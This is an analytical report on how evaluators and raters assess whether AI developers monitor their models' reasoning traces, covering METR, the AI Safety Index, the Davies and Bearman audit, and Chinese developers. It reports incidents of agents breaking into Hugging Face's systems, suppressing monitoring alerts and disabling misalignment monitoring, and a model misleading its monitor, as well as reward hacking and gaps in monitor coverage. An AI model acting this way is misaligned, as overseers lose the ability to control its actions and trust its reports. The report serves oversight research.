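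The assessment is also the clearest public evidence that Anthropic has a monitor that reads traces. In its survey answer, the company had mentioned only a "nuanced rigorous approach". It now says it also runs an offline classifier on internal use of its models, with instructions aimed at incidents like these. It does not say whether that classifier reads traces or what share of internal use either system covers.

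Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for further incidents and missed the fourth case, which it found in August while gathering records for METR. It then used a simple filter to search about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the filter selected. It found no further case as severe. This was a search after the fact for one kind of event, not continuous monitoring of all those transcripts.

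METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. It has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. If METR started when Anthropic announced the agreement, the eight weeks would end in early November.

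### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose an acceptable risk. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other material from the company. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed it again. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section on the dangers of automating AI research, also before and after Anthropic revised it. METR publishes both versions of each review, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its judgement changed when the company changed its text. These reviews are outside checks of the fifth grade, but they check an argument about risk, and monitoring is at most one part of that argument.

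Anthropic published its next risk report, covering February to July, on 14 August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks. That safeguard concerns misuse by people, and nothing suggests that the gap affected trace monitoring. But it shows that a company can be wrong about what a monitor covers for almost a year.

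### METR's assessment of four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR asked whether AI agents inside a company could start operating without the company's knowledge or control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which METR dates from 16 February to 16 March. All four let METR test internal models with access to the models' reasoning traces and showed it non-public evidence about how they control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR's own summary, which Backlist reposted as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

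Outside testing has found gaps in the coverage of developers' monitors and has also produced an argument for reading traces. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, testing its monitoring by playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming, which are the equivalent of a model's trace. The comparison is imperfect because a person can plan without writing anything down, but current models still need written reasoning for much of their hardest work. METR also concludes that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors, but it reached that conclusion before GPT-6 Astra, which can do far more without a trace.

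METR's published conclusions do not establish what Google and Meta monitor. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary and so a weak source, says that the companies answered questionnaires about their monitoring practices. If that is right, METR knows much more about the two companies than it has published. The summary also says that any company could have withdrawn before publication and METR would have treated it as if it had never taken part. Such a rule makes it easier for companies to agree to take part, but it would also mean that readers cannot tell whether a fifth company withdrew because it disliked the result.

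METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, the companies withheld no further information that mattered to its conclusions, which concerned the risk from agents inside the companies in early 2026. A fact about one company's monitoring coverage could be unimportant to those conclusions but still necessary for comparing Google with OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) says that METR plans a second round of tests.

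### Who gets to read raw traces

Evaluators need raw traces to check almost anything a developer reports about them. Davies and Bearman make access for qualified outsiders the first of their five proposed disclosures, because nobody can reproduce a score for legibility, faithfulness or uplift without the text it is based on. They also want outsiders to see details of a model's architecture, which could show whether the model reasons in ways that don't appear in its traces. They accept that developers have legitimate reasons for caution, since competitors could train their own models on the traces, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information.

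As the Future of Life Institute summarises the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. They must give these evaluators enough time, information and computing power, as well as adequate access to the model. Examples include access to chains of thought, the model's internal activity and versions with the fewest safeguards. Because these are only examples, a company could argue that some other form of access is adequate. The code's provisions on evaluation also do not ensure that the public hears about incidents. Küsters thinks the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, because the law exempts testing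 before a model reaches the market.

The institute's comparison of outside evaluators' access in 2025 shows how little developers said about traces. Its entries cover filters, time limits and rights to publish, but none covers whether evaluators could read raw traces. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators between two and three weeks and, at most, a version without safety training or filters. Google DeepMind gave outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro between three and five weeks, with filters switched off but only "black-box" access, meaning they could send requests and read the responses. xAI reported giving more than five weeks with a version that lacked safety training. Anthropic gave AISI and Apollo Research early versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute found no mention of outside evaluators for Meta's Llama 4.

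By 2026, all four companies in METR's assessment had shown it raw traces. This was progress, but access still varied between evaluations. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two days, and AISI had to use OpenAI's own models to process full traces. Two days is enough for an evaluator to judge how a model behaves in a set of tests, but finding out whether a monitor reads every training run requires access to the company's systems and a list of what runs on them.

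Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, could have both. METR's researcher at Anthropic is the nearest example so far, but his task was to test the monitoring software, not to measure how much of the company's activity it covers. In October Davies and Bearman recommended that embedded evaluators or an independent verification body repeat their audit of developers' disclosures with deeper access. The audit leaves out coverage, so the evaluators would have to add it.

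## Independent ratings and audits of public documents

Most people who compare AI developers on safety grade them from the outside, using what the companies publish and sometimes their answers to questions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on safety in general and includes one indicator for how they monitor their own use of AI. Davies and Bearman, in a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, grade three companies on what they disclose about reasoning traces.

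A company's claim gains no support when a rater repeats it. OpenAI described its monitor for coding agents in a blog post and again in the institute's survey, and the institute based OpenAI's index entry on both. The three sources count as one piece of evidence because they all rely on OpenAI's own account.

### How the AI Safety Index works

In July, the institute published the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the fourth so far. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute chose them mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no model near the top then.

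Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. On 20 April they also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, with 16 questions about whistleblowing and three about internal deployment. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, and Z.ai replied.

Seven reviewers, mostly professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance, then gave each company a letter grade for each domain the institute had assigned them based on their expertise. They graded each domain as a whole and could weight its indicators however they liked. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It kept each reviewer's grades confidential.

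The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies claim, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. Its cut-off date of 3 June came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic published its September account of its own monitors.

### The indicator on internal monitoring

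The institute's existential safety category, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI systems, includes an indicator called Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions. It assesses whether companies "have implemented or prepared monitoring and control systems" to detect and prevent harm from misaligned models during internal deployment. The institute looks for concrete plans tied to capability thresholds, published methods for testing controls, and procedures for investigating a model that may be scheming (appearing aligned while pursuing other goals). General statements about monitoring, without technical details, thresholds or dates, do not meet the standard.

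Research on monitoring does not count either, unless the company states whether it has put the research into practice or plans to. This rule separates monitoring from monitorability better than most public discussion does. OpenAI's suite of monitorability tests and Google DeepMind's experiments with monitors that read Gemini's traces would earn no credit by themselves.

But the definition has gaps too. "Implemented or prepared" counts a planned monitor as well as a running one. The indicator covers only internal deployment, which leaves out training runs and customer traffic. It also doesn't require anyone to read traces, so a company could satisfy it with a monitor that checks only its agents' actions.

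The Future of Life Institute recorded the following for the nine companies. The last column gives each company's grade for the whole existential-safety domain.

| Company | What the institute found on internal monitoring | Mentions traces? | Existential-safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A running monitor for standard internal coding agents, and illustrative safeguards in its framework | Yes, among the things the monitor reads | D+ |
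| Google DeepMind | Extra safeguards if it judges the risk from internal deployment unacceptable | Yes, as an example of such a safeguard | D |
| Anthropic | A promise to collect logs and have AI analyse them, tied to a threshold for automated research | No | D+ |
| Meta | A promise to assess the risk from internal use, drawing on monitoring and tests | No | F |
| Z.ai | No public plan, but survey answers about internal safeguards | No | F |
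| xAI | No public plan | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No public plan | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No public plan | No | F |
| Mistral | No public plan | No | F |

OpenAI is the only company in this table that says it already has a monitor reading traces. But Anthropic's row is now out of date, because in September the company described an offline monitor that reads traces. Anyone relying on the index alone would wrongly conclude that only OpenAI had disclosed one.

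A company with no public plan may still have safeguards. The institute found no public plan from Z.ai, but the company reported several internal safeguards when asked. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, listed below Z.ai, did not return the survey, so the index can show only that the institute found no public plan from them. They may have no monitoring, or they may have systems they have never described.

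### Why no grade isolates trace monitoring

Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+ for existential safety, although the reviewers had evidence of a running trace monitor for only one of them. Meta, which had promised to assess internal use, received the same F as companies with no public plan. These grades do not rank the companies by how they monitor traces, and they could not, given how they are calculated.

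Existential safety has four indicators: the company's strategy for advanced AI, its internal monitoring, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. Suppose that a reviewer gave them equal weight. Internal monitoring would then make up a quarter of the domain score and, because there are six domains, one twenty-fourth of the overall score. If a company went from the worst possible performance on internal monitoring (0) to a straight A (4.0), its domain score would rise by a full point, but its overall score would rise by only 0.17:

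4.0 × 1/4 × 1/6 = 0.17

Anthropic scores 2.66 overall and OpenAI 2.28, a gap of 0.38. Even a perfect score on the indicator would cover less than half of that gap, and reading traces is only one way to score well on it. The indicator's real weight could be higher or lower than assumed here, since the reviewers chose their own weights.

Their published comments suggest that monitoring had little influence. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest in this domain only because of their stronger records of research and support for outside researchers. The institute counted 46 relevant safety publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI, against nine from Meta and four from Alibaba. It found none from the other four companies. Among the industry's constructive efforts on existential safety, it lists Google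 DeepMind's "monitoring commitments". It credits OpenAI, which has a monitor running, for its call for institutions to govern AI instead.

The Future of Life Institute reports in its summary that some reviewers also doubted trace monitorability itself, along with interpretability (the study of a network's internal activity), because "detection is not prevention". This is a fair objection to monitors that only raise alerts or read logs, but not to one that blocks an action before it takes effect.

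The institute reports one criticism aimed specifically at traces, that chain-of-thought monitoring is "an untrustworthy post-hoc fine-tuning method" that companies present as revealing a model's genuine reasoning. This is partly right. Astra's rationales for its health advice left out the opinion that had swayed it, and Claude Mythos 5 convinced its monitor that it was in a simulation. But monitoring means reading a model's output and involves no fine-tuning, or further training. The criticism also doesn't address the argument by Korbak and colleagues that long chains of reasoning in current models have to pass through the written text.

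Reviewers may give OpenAI more or less credit for reading its models' reasoning traces depending on how much they trust those traces. The institute averages the reviewers' judgements and publishes only the result. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a D+ reflects a company's practice, its lack of disclosure, its other work in the domain or a reviewer's opinion of monitoring traces at all.

The Future of Life Institute gives every company a short list of ways to improve its score. None of the nine lists includes reading reasoning traces or publishing how many of them a monitor reads. The Institute urges OpenAI, for example, to evaluate internal-deployment risks before broad internal use, and tells Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection.

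#### Earlier editions and the next one

The institute published its first index, covering six companies, in 2024, and two more editions in July and December 2025. In 2026 it kept 35 indicators from the December edition, called Winter 2025, and added two, on major safety incidents and military use, so the indicator on internal monitoring was already in the Winter 2025 edition.

The evidence under that indicator has changed a great deal since the 2025 editions. OpenAI described its running monitor in 2026, so neither edition could have recorded it, and the frameworks quoted for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are also 2026 versions. Despite OpenAI's announcement of a monitor, its overall grade on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard fell from C+ in Winter 2025 to C in Summer 2026. That fall is uncertain, because another passage in the Summer 2026 edition lists the same score of 2.28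 as a C+.

Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C, while Meta rose from D to D+ and xAI fell from D to F. Reviewers complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges to pause development. A developer could easily lose more credit for that than it gained from better monitoring.

As of July 2026, the Summer edition was the latest the Future of Life Institute had listed. The index comes out twice a year, so the next edition would be due around December. It would be the first to reflect the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's promise of wider coverage and Anthropic's tests of its offline monitor.

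### What a yes in the survey would mean

The survey was the institute's chance to get behind the public documents. In one of its three questions on internal deployment, the Future of Life Institute asked which safeguards a company requires before it deploys a frontier model broadly among its staff. Companies could choose from six:

- safeguards against misuse that operate while the model runs
- limits on access to "helpful-only" models, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests
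- logging all inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days
- a written plan to start logging once models reach a certain capability
- analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity
- live monitoring, with automatic editing or replacement of suspicious outputs

They could also answer "none of the above" or describe something else.

None of these options mentions reasoning traces, and the word "outputs" is ambiguous. One company might count everything its model generates, including the reasoning, while another might count only what the user sees, particularly if it hides raw traces from its customers. Two companies with identical logs could therefore honestly give different answers.

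A company that answers yes to the options on logging or analysis claims only that it keeps records or looks through them. To learn whether the company reads reasoning traces, the institute would have had to ask in what share of internal agent sessions a monitor checks the raw reasoning, and whether it does so before or after the agent acts.

OpenAI ticked none of the six safeguards and referred the institute to an earlier answer, where it had described its monitor in its own words. That description was the most informative reply on this subject, but a count of ticks would have placed OpenAI behind Z.ai, which ticked four.

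In another question, the institute asked for companies' opinions about reasoning. Companies could endorse any of three principles: that models should reason in ways people can understand, that developers should be cautious about training pressures that encourage models to obscure their reasoning, and that companies should disclose such pressures. A company could endorse all three without running a monitor. OpenAI chose only the second. It didn't choose the first, although in the same answer it quoted its own commitment to keep its models' traces "as faithful and legible as possible". It didn't choose the third either, although it pointed to its disclosure that graders had accidentally seen some models' traces. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI disagreed with these two principles or objected to the wording.

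The Future of Life Institute asked developers what the highest level of access was that outside evaluators had received. The options ranged from an ordinary connection with the usual filters to direct access to a model's weights or internal activity, with no separate option for reasoning traces. OpenAI added that it gives evaluators "visible Chain of Thought access" when they require it, which might mean access to raw traces or to the summaries that users receive.

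OpenAI also said that, during tests of GPT-5.5, it let AISI see how some of its monitors were designed and read the monitors' reasoning. That access would help an outsider find out why a monitor had missed something. But the tests were of safeguards, including those against biological misuse, so they are not evidence that AISI has examined the monitor for internal coding agents.

### Davies and Bearman's audit

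Davies and Bearman address the narrower question of what a developer should publish so that outsiders can tell whether its models' traces are still useful. The November 2026 version of their audit covers the latest system cards and a year of published research from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

They describe trace monitoring as a chain of five conditions. The model must write a trace and need it for complex reasoning. The trace must be in readable language and reflect the model's actual computation. A monitor must be able to catch harmful behaviour, and it must do better with the trace than by watching actions alone. If an early condition fails, later ones tend to fail too. For example, if the coding agent started to reason in private shorthand, a monitor would miss more of its hacks and gain less from the trace, but the legibility score should show where the problem began.

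#### Choosing what to measure

From research papers, company disclosures and other sources, the authors drew up 21 things a developer might report. They scored each from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

- how much it would reveal about monitorability
- whether a validated way of measuring it exists
- whether outsiders could verify the result
- how easily the developer could collect it
- how likely developers would be to agree to publish it

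The maximum was 25. Davies and Bearman then picked the strongest candidates for each condition. They refer to five indicators, but two are combinations, so the five cover eight of the original 21 candidates.

| Indicator | Candidates it includes, with scores out of 25 | Mark for all three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access and architecture | Third-party access to raw traces (22); details of the model's basic design (17) | Partial |
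| Naturalness | How easily people can read the trace (18) | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Tests that paraphrase the trace (20), plant hints (19), or alter and remove parts of it (19) | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour the monitor catches or misses (19) | Partial |
| Uplift | What the monitor gains from seeing the trace (16) | Full |

Davies and Bearman chose within each condition, so a high score did not guarantee selection. Real incidents in which a model got past a monitor scored 18, two points more than uplift, but were not selected because detection rates scored 19 in the same condition. Davies and Bearman call such incidents the most direct evidence of failure and note that aviation and nuclear power offer precedents for reporting them. But they expect developers to resist reporting, and they consider the methods for measuring incidents less mature.

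A one-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference, because Davies and Bearman defined only the ends of their scale and the choice between a 2 and a 3 is a matter of judgement. In the original version, the first author assigned the scores and the second reviewed them. They consulted about ten researchers, some at frontier AI companies, but no one else scored the candidates independently. Davies and Bearman acknowledge both limits and describe the precise rankings as indicative.

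The selection also leaves out the training practices that can make traces misleading. The paper calls optimisation pressure on traces, meaning training that rewards or penalises what they contain, the best-documented cause of obfuscation. It gives this item the top score for how much it would reveal but the lowest for outside verification, and a total of only 12. The difficulty of verification is a sensible reason to prefer other disclosures, since a developer could misreport its training. But the omission means that OpenAI and Anthropic would lose no marks for having accidentally exposed traces to their training signals, unless the damage showed up in another test.

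#### What the marks hide

All three developers received full marks for uplift and partial marks for everything else, despite large differences between them. Davies and Bearman typically give a partial mark when a company reports on only one subject or method, publishes in a research paper instead of a system card, or gives summaries instead of raw data. On faithfulness, for example, Anthropic received a partial mark for the scores in its system cards, and Google DeepMind received the same mark for its separate research papers.

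Some marks don't seem to match the definitions. To meet the proposed standard for uplift, a developer should report how well a monitor performs when it sees only the actions, only the trace, and everything, across several kinds of threat, including a case where biased reasoning in the trace might mislead the monitor. OpenAI and Google DeepMind report results for all three conditions. For Anthropic, the authors cite comparisons with and without reasoning on one sabotage test, SHADE-Arena. Anthropic's full mark looks generous given their own description of a partial mark. Google DeepMind receives only a partial mark for naturalness, although the authors state that it reports legibility in line with their proposed measure.

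Davies and Bearman argue that full reporting is feasible because each indicator has been reported by at least one developer. By their own marks, though, no developer has fully reported four of the five indicators. The audit shows that companies can publish something on each subject, but not that they would publish everything Davies and Bearman want.

Google DeepMind has said it may let outside evaluators see raw traces when this is proportionate to a particular purpose. In October, Anthropic said it would "generally seek" to share information about a model's architecture if it was highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned about leaks. Both statements leave the company to decide when its condition is met.

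The criteria are also still changing. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Davies and Oliver Guest asked for third-party access to traces plus four indicators. Davies and Bearman's later version adds architecture to the first item, because of reports that a model might keep writing traces while doing more of its reasoning elsewhere. It also replaces the measure of naturalness, the share of the trace that counted as human language, with a rating of how easily a person can follow the trace. Comparing a company's marks across the two versions therefore doesn't reliably show whether it became more open.

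#### The missing question of coverage

Davies and Bearman explicitly leave out whether a monitor runs on all relevant traffic. This limit is reasonable for a paper about monitorability, but it makes the marks unsuitable for deciding who monitors what. Two developers with the same excellent published test results would receive the same marks even if one ran its monitor on every internal agent and the other on one agent in a hundred.

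Something close to this happened at OpenAI, which published its system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, including the kind of uplift results that earn full marks. Two days later its agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, began breaking into Hugging Face's production systems with no trace monitor in place. The card helped readers judge how much a monitor could gain from reading Sol's traces, but it could not help them find out that these agents' traces were going unread.

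Davies and Bearman come closest to addressing whether developers monitor their models in production in their advice on detection. They want developers to disclose any important differences between the monitor they tested and the one they use in production, especially limitations that might reduce confidence in the production monitor. An honest answer would reveal if a company had tested a monitor but never deployed one, but it would not show what share of activity a production monitor reads.

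Davies and Bearman illustrate weaknesses in coverage with an exercise from October 2026 in which METR tried to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The exercise is a reason to read OpenAI's statement about "all standard internal coding agent deployments" with some caution. The testers had access to the monitoring systems, and an audit of system cards could hardly have produced the same example.

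Later disclosures can also reveal things that the marks miss. The paper describes an OpenAI report from October on a case of misaligned agent activity, whose title refers to suppressing monitoring alerts and disabling misalignment monitoring. OpenAI printed plain-language versions of some agents' reasoning beside the originals, presumably because the originals were hard to read. A model's mean legibility score could therefore be high even if its traces from a serious incident were hard to understand without rewording.

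#### Whether publicity protects monitorability

Davies and Bearman hope that regular reporting will deter companies from letting their traces deteriorate, and reassure each developer that its rivals are bearing the same burden. Astra was an early test of the deterrent effect. OpenAI's report of a substantial decline drew press coverage and questions from US senator Chris Van Hollen, but the company had released the model despite the decline. Davies and Bearman accept that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

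OpenAI attracted the criticism because it had published the evidence. A developer that had measured nothing, or kept its results private, would have given reporters and senators much less to ask about. If only some companies report, they may be criticised more for candour than for poor monitorability, which strengthens the audit's case for a shared standard. But the three audited companies already disclose more than most, and if only they followed the standard, other developers would still have an incentive to stay quiet.

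### SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index

Three other projects often appear alongside the AI Safety Index, but they add little about traces.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. Its four categories are identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The Future of Life Institute uses the same categories for its domain on safety frameworks. Treating risks includes safeguards and "continuous monitoring throughout the AI lifecycle", but this monitoring covers the management of risks in general. None of the categories is specific to reasoning traces, though a promise to monitor them could presumably earn credit as a safeguard, along with many other measures. Since SaferAI rates what frameworks contain, a company that monitored every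 trace but didn't mention it in its framework would have no obvious way to earn credit for it.

AI Lab Watch, by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates in more technical detail what companies do to prevent catastrophes. Its last update was in September 2025, before OpenAI described its coding-agent monitor and before the 2026 incidents, so it can't show who monitors traces now. The Future of Life Institute's index still uses its list of safety research as the basis for publication counts. That list includes interpretability, dangerous-capability tests and other research relevant to extreme risks, but it excludes model cards. A company could therefore raise its count by publishing a paper on monitorability but not by reporting the same results in a system card, and neither document would show that a monitor was running.

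The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University, compares how openly developers describe their models. The editions the institute cites date from October 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, so they came too early to compare how developers monitor reasoning traces. They can help show how open a company was about its earlier systems, but a high score is not evidence that anyone monitors its models' reasoning today.

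## What is known about Chinese developers

Z.ai, a Beijing company that makes the GLM models, told the Future of Life Institute more about how it monitors its own use of AI than DeepSeek or Alibaba did, but it didn't mention reasoning traces. Even less is known about monitoring at Moonshot AI, MiniMax, ByteDance and Xiaomi. These companies' models are much easier to study than their monitoring, because several of the companies publish their models' weights. Outsiders can therefore read those models' raw traces, whereas OpenAI shows its models' raw traces only to selected evaluators.

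### Z.ai's survey answers

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked companies which safeguards they require for broad internal use of their models, and Z.ai ticked four. It said it uses safeguards against misuse while a model runs, logs all inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, analyses all internal interactions for abnormal activity, and monitors outputs live. The live monitoring includes automatically editing suspicious outputs or resampling them, which means discarding an output and having the model produce another.

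If the coding agent proposed to delete the failing tests, Z.ai's live monitoring system might replace the command before it took effect. OpenAI has not claimed that its coding-agent monitor, which alerts staff, can do this.

But the institute wrote these descriptions, and Z.ai only selected them. OpenAI explained what kind of model does its monitoring and listed what that model reads. Z.ai gave no such explanation, so outsiders don't know how its monitor works, how often it flags anything or who responds. It is also unclear whether Z.ai counts reasoning among its models' outputs.

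Z.ai could truthfully say "all" even if no monitor watched its agents during training and tests. The institute defines broad internal deployment as many teams having access for normal use, and treats access for teams still testing or developing a model as a separate level. Monitoring matters during tests too, since OpenAI's agents were taking one when they broke into Hugging Face.

Z.ai's survey answers seem to have changed between 2025 and 2026. Judging by the order of the columns in the 2025 answers that the Future of Life Institute published, Z.ai ticked only two safeguards that year: logging, and restricted access to models without training to refuse harmful requests. It may have added analysis and live monitoring since then, but in 2026 it no longer ticked restricted access. It also said in 2025 that it required the same risk management for internal and external deployments, but in 2026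 it said its internal requirements were less stringent. Z.ai may have changed its policies, or another employee may have interpreted the questions differently.

Z.ai's technical publications contain little that could be used to check the answers. The evaluation section of *GLM-5* (2026), its report on the model of that name, compares the model with rivals on reasoning, coding and agentic tasks, and introduces an internal set of programming tests, some of them long. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, but the institute found no details of those evaluations. GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI can find vulnerabilities in real software. The institute did not count this as a risk assessment.

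Z.ai's unverified survey answer makes it more likely that the company runs some automated check on its internal models, because Z.ai gave the answer under its own name and employees who know the systems could recognise a false claim. The institute had found no public plan for internal monitoring at the company, so the answer also gives an auditor or a journalist something specific to ask about. In the five grades of evidence, it is a claim that a monitor is running, with coverage stated for broad internal use. But the claim is only about monitoring in general, so it is almost no evidence about whether the monitor reads reasoning traces.

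Z.ai endorsed two of the institute's three principles: keeping reasoning readable, and being cautious about training that encourages models to obscure their reasoning. It did not endorse the third, disclosing such training pressures. Its support for readable reasoning is at most a stated intention.

Z.ai's other answers suggest that its safety staff work mainly on product safety. It said its Safety Center has more than ten technical employees and covers immediate product safety, including safety classifiers and preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). But it also reported some testing for deception or autonomous behaviour, in which it trained a model to do well at potentially dangerous tasks, so it has at least considered the kind of danger that trace monitoring addresses. It says it has an internal strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control, but has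 not published it because the field is developing quickly and much remains uncertain.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and four companies outside the index

Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba returned the institute's survey, and the institute found no public plan from either company to monitor internal use. It also found no mention of DeepSeek testing its V4 model for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities.

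In October 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, covered DeepSeek's efforts to mitigate reward hacking by agents. These efforts do not show that DeepSeek reads reasoning traces. Reading traces is one way to catch reward hacking, but a developer can also fix the scoring or inspect the finished work.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* notes that Alibaba published a report on its alignment measures, red teaming and content-screening tools. Such tools can block a harmful answer without checking whether an agent plans to deceive its user.

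Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with disclosing its models' misaligned tendencies more openly than its peers did. They also mentioned an incident of "agentic behaviors without permission", which they thought Alibaba had addressed properly. Internal monitoring is meant to catch such behaviour, but a firewall alert, an ordinary log or a complaint could also have exposed it, so the incident is not evidence that Alibaba monitored its models' reasoning traces.

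The institute's index does not cover Moonshot AI, MiniMax, ByteDance or Xiaomi. In October, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had restricted offensive cyber use of Kimi and that ByteDance had a new safety department. Limits on cyberattacks protect mainly against misuse by customers, and a safety department does not necessarily monitor reasoning traces.

Stock-market filings may become a better source. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* noted in February 2026 that Z.ai's and MiniMax's IPO disclosures offered a new view of how Chinese developers talk about safety. A specific claim about monitoring in such a filing would deserve more weight than a ticked box in a survey, because a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors.

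| Developer | What is on record | Monitoring of traces or outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Logging, analysis and live monitoring of broad internal use, by its own account | Outputs; traces not mentioned |
| Alibaba | Content screening tools; no public plan for internal monitoring | Content screening; no mention of traces found |
| DeepSeek | Measures against reward hacking by agents; no public plan for internal monitoring | Neither found |
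| Moonshot AI | Curbs on offensive cyber use | Neither found |
| MiniMax | Disclosures in filings for its public offering | Neither found |
| ByteDance | A new safety department | Neither found |
| Xiaomi | No statement on monitoring found | Neither found |

The findings in the last four entries are weaker than the one for DeepSeek because the institute did not search these companies' documents or send them its questions. Their technical reports, particularly those in Chinese, may contain relevant statements that outside assessments have missed.

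### What assessments of Chinese AI safety measure

Concordia AI publishes the most extensive regular assessments of AI safety in China. Its reports cover industry practices, policy, technical research, and expert and public opinion, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk by Concordia staff member Ng. The latest edition appeared in July 2026.

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models over the previous six months, a substantial portion of them from 11 research groups. The Future of Life Institute used different criteria and a different period, but it counted few papers from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which suggests that much of the Chinese research comes from outside these three companies. An outside group's paper on monitoring would not show that any of the three runs a monitor.

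Concordia AI also tests models itself and publishes the results on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety had stagnated against loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. These findings make internal monitoring look more important, but they concern the models' behaviour and don't show whether developers monitor it. A developer could monitor every agent and still score badly because its model is dangerous, or score well without monitoring anything.

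The same limit applies to a Chinese evaluation described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A major state-linked think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In a separate report, the think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. Officials who share that view would have little reason to ask companies how they monitor for misaligned agents. But the official view may be changing. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks.

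Inspecting a company's logs and monitors would reveal much more about its monitoring practice than testing its models. METR has done some of this work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but no Chinese developer took part in its four-company assessment.

### What Chinese rules require

Chinese law gives companies more reason to report to regulators than to the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, national rules require providers to file details of their algorithms, carry out security assessments before deployment, label AI-generated content, keep records of where their training data came from, and meet requirements on what their models refuse to do. Penalties include suspension of a service and fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Companies also tend to follow officially voluntary standards, because regulators refer to them when judging compliance. One such standard, GB/T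 45654-2025, provides the method for the required security assessments.

None of these duties, as the institute describes them, would require a developer to tell the public whether it reads its agents' traces. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the institute suggests that this difference may be part of the reason Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments. In its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute concluded that domestic rules, including those on labelling and incident reporting, gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western companies on some indicators. A company that publishes little may therefore have told its regulator a good deal about its safety practices in general.

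A Chinese developer is less likely to have told the regulator about monitoring for misaligned agents. In its 2026 review, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national or local rules, technical standards or drafts in China relevant to its existential-safety category, which includes internal monitoring. It found only official speeches and policy guidance, mainly the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025.

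Two organisations under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, issued the framework. One of them, TC260, writes many of China's technical standards for AI. The framework calls on China to "strictly prevent loss of control risks" that could threaten humanity's survival, and asks developers to test regularly whether their models might pose such risks. It is not binding, but it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

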